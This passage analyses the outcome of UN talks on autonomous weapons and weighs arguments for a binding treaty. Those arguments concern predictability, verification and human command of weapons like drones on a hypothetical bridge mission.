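The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result watered down.

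About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and decisions require consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* points out that any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a new measure. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations. The law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically limits what they may target or where and when they may operate.

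### Should the limits be law?

The ICRC wants a binding treaty because people cannot easily predict or limit what these weapons will do, which makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. The treaty would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the others. Stop Killer Robots and one of its members, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, take similar positions. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots argue that states should act before armed forces come to depend on the weapons.

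Events in Washington give some support to the ICRC's case for a treaty, because a government can change its own policy whenever it wants. The US directive contained a waiver from the start, and a president could order a new version in 90 days. A treaty would be harder to change and would apply the limits to every country that joined. If only one side's drones must stop after two strikes, that side loses bridges to an enemy without the limit.

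Payne opposes prohibition because he expects that rivals won't cooperate and definitions won't hold. The Geneva result supports him on cooperation, at least for the states with the most to give up. The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms that international discussions still have no agreed definition. But disagreement about borderline cases need not prevent a treaty, since states could start with clear ones, such as a weapon that hunts people by itself. Verification seems to me the harder problem, because a rival could keep to the limits in every exercise and then, when war starts, change a software setting so that its drones no longer wait for approval.

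The CNAS principles would permit autonomous weapons under a human commander who is responsible for the decision to use them. This works well if the commander can roughly foresee what the weapon will do, so it depends on the predictability that the ICRC wants the law to require. Holding her responsible gives her a reason to ask for small areas and short missions, but it cannot help her recognise a fault that the tests missed.

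Devitt's case for "meaningful human command" also puts most of the human contribution before launch, in the commander's advance control directive. This has an advantage over relying on supervision, because the commander's choices still apply if communications are jammed. The limits are the easiest part of the directive to get right. The commander can choose a 500-metre circle without knowing whether the weapon will encounter an ambulance or a defecting company, but to write a rule about when to destroy the bridge, she has to imagine the circumstances.

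The bridge mission would probably satisfy much of what the ICRC asks for, because it targets vehicles in a small area for a short time. But the drones might fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, because clean tests cannot establish how they will behave in new situations. A treaty that banned every weapon with some unpredictable behaviour would ban these drones, and perhaps Patriot too. If the treaty allowed a little unpredictability, negotiators would have to decide how much, and they might reasonably accept more on an empty road for an hour than in a town for a week.
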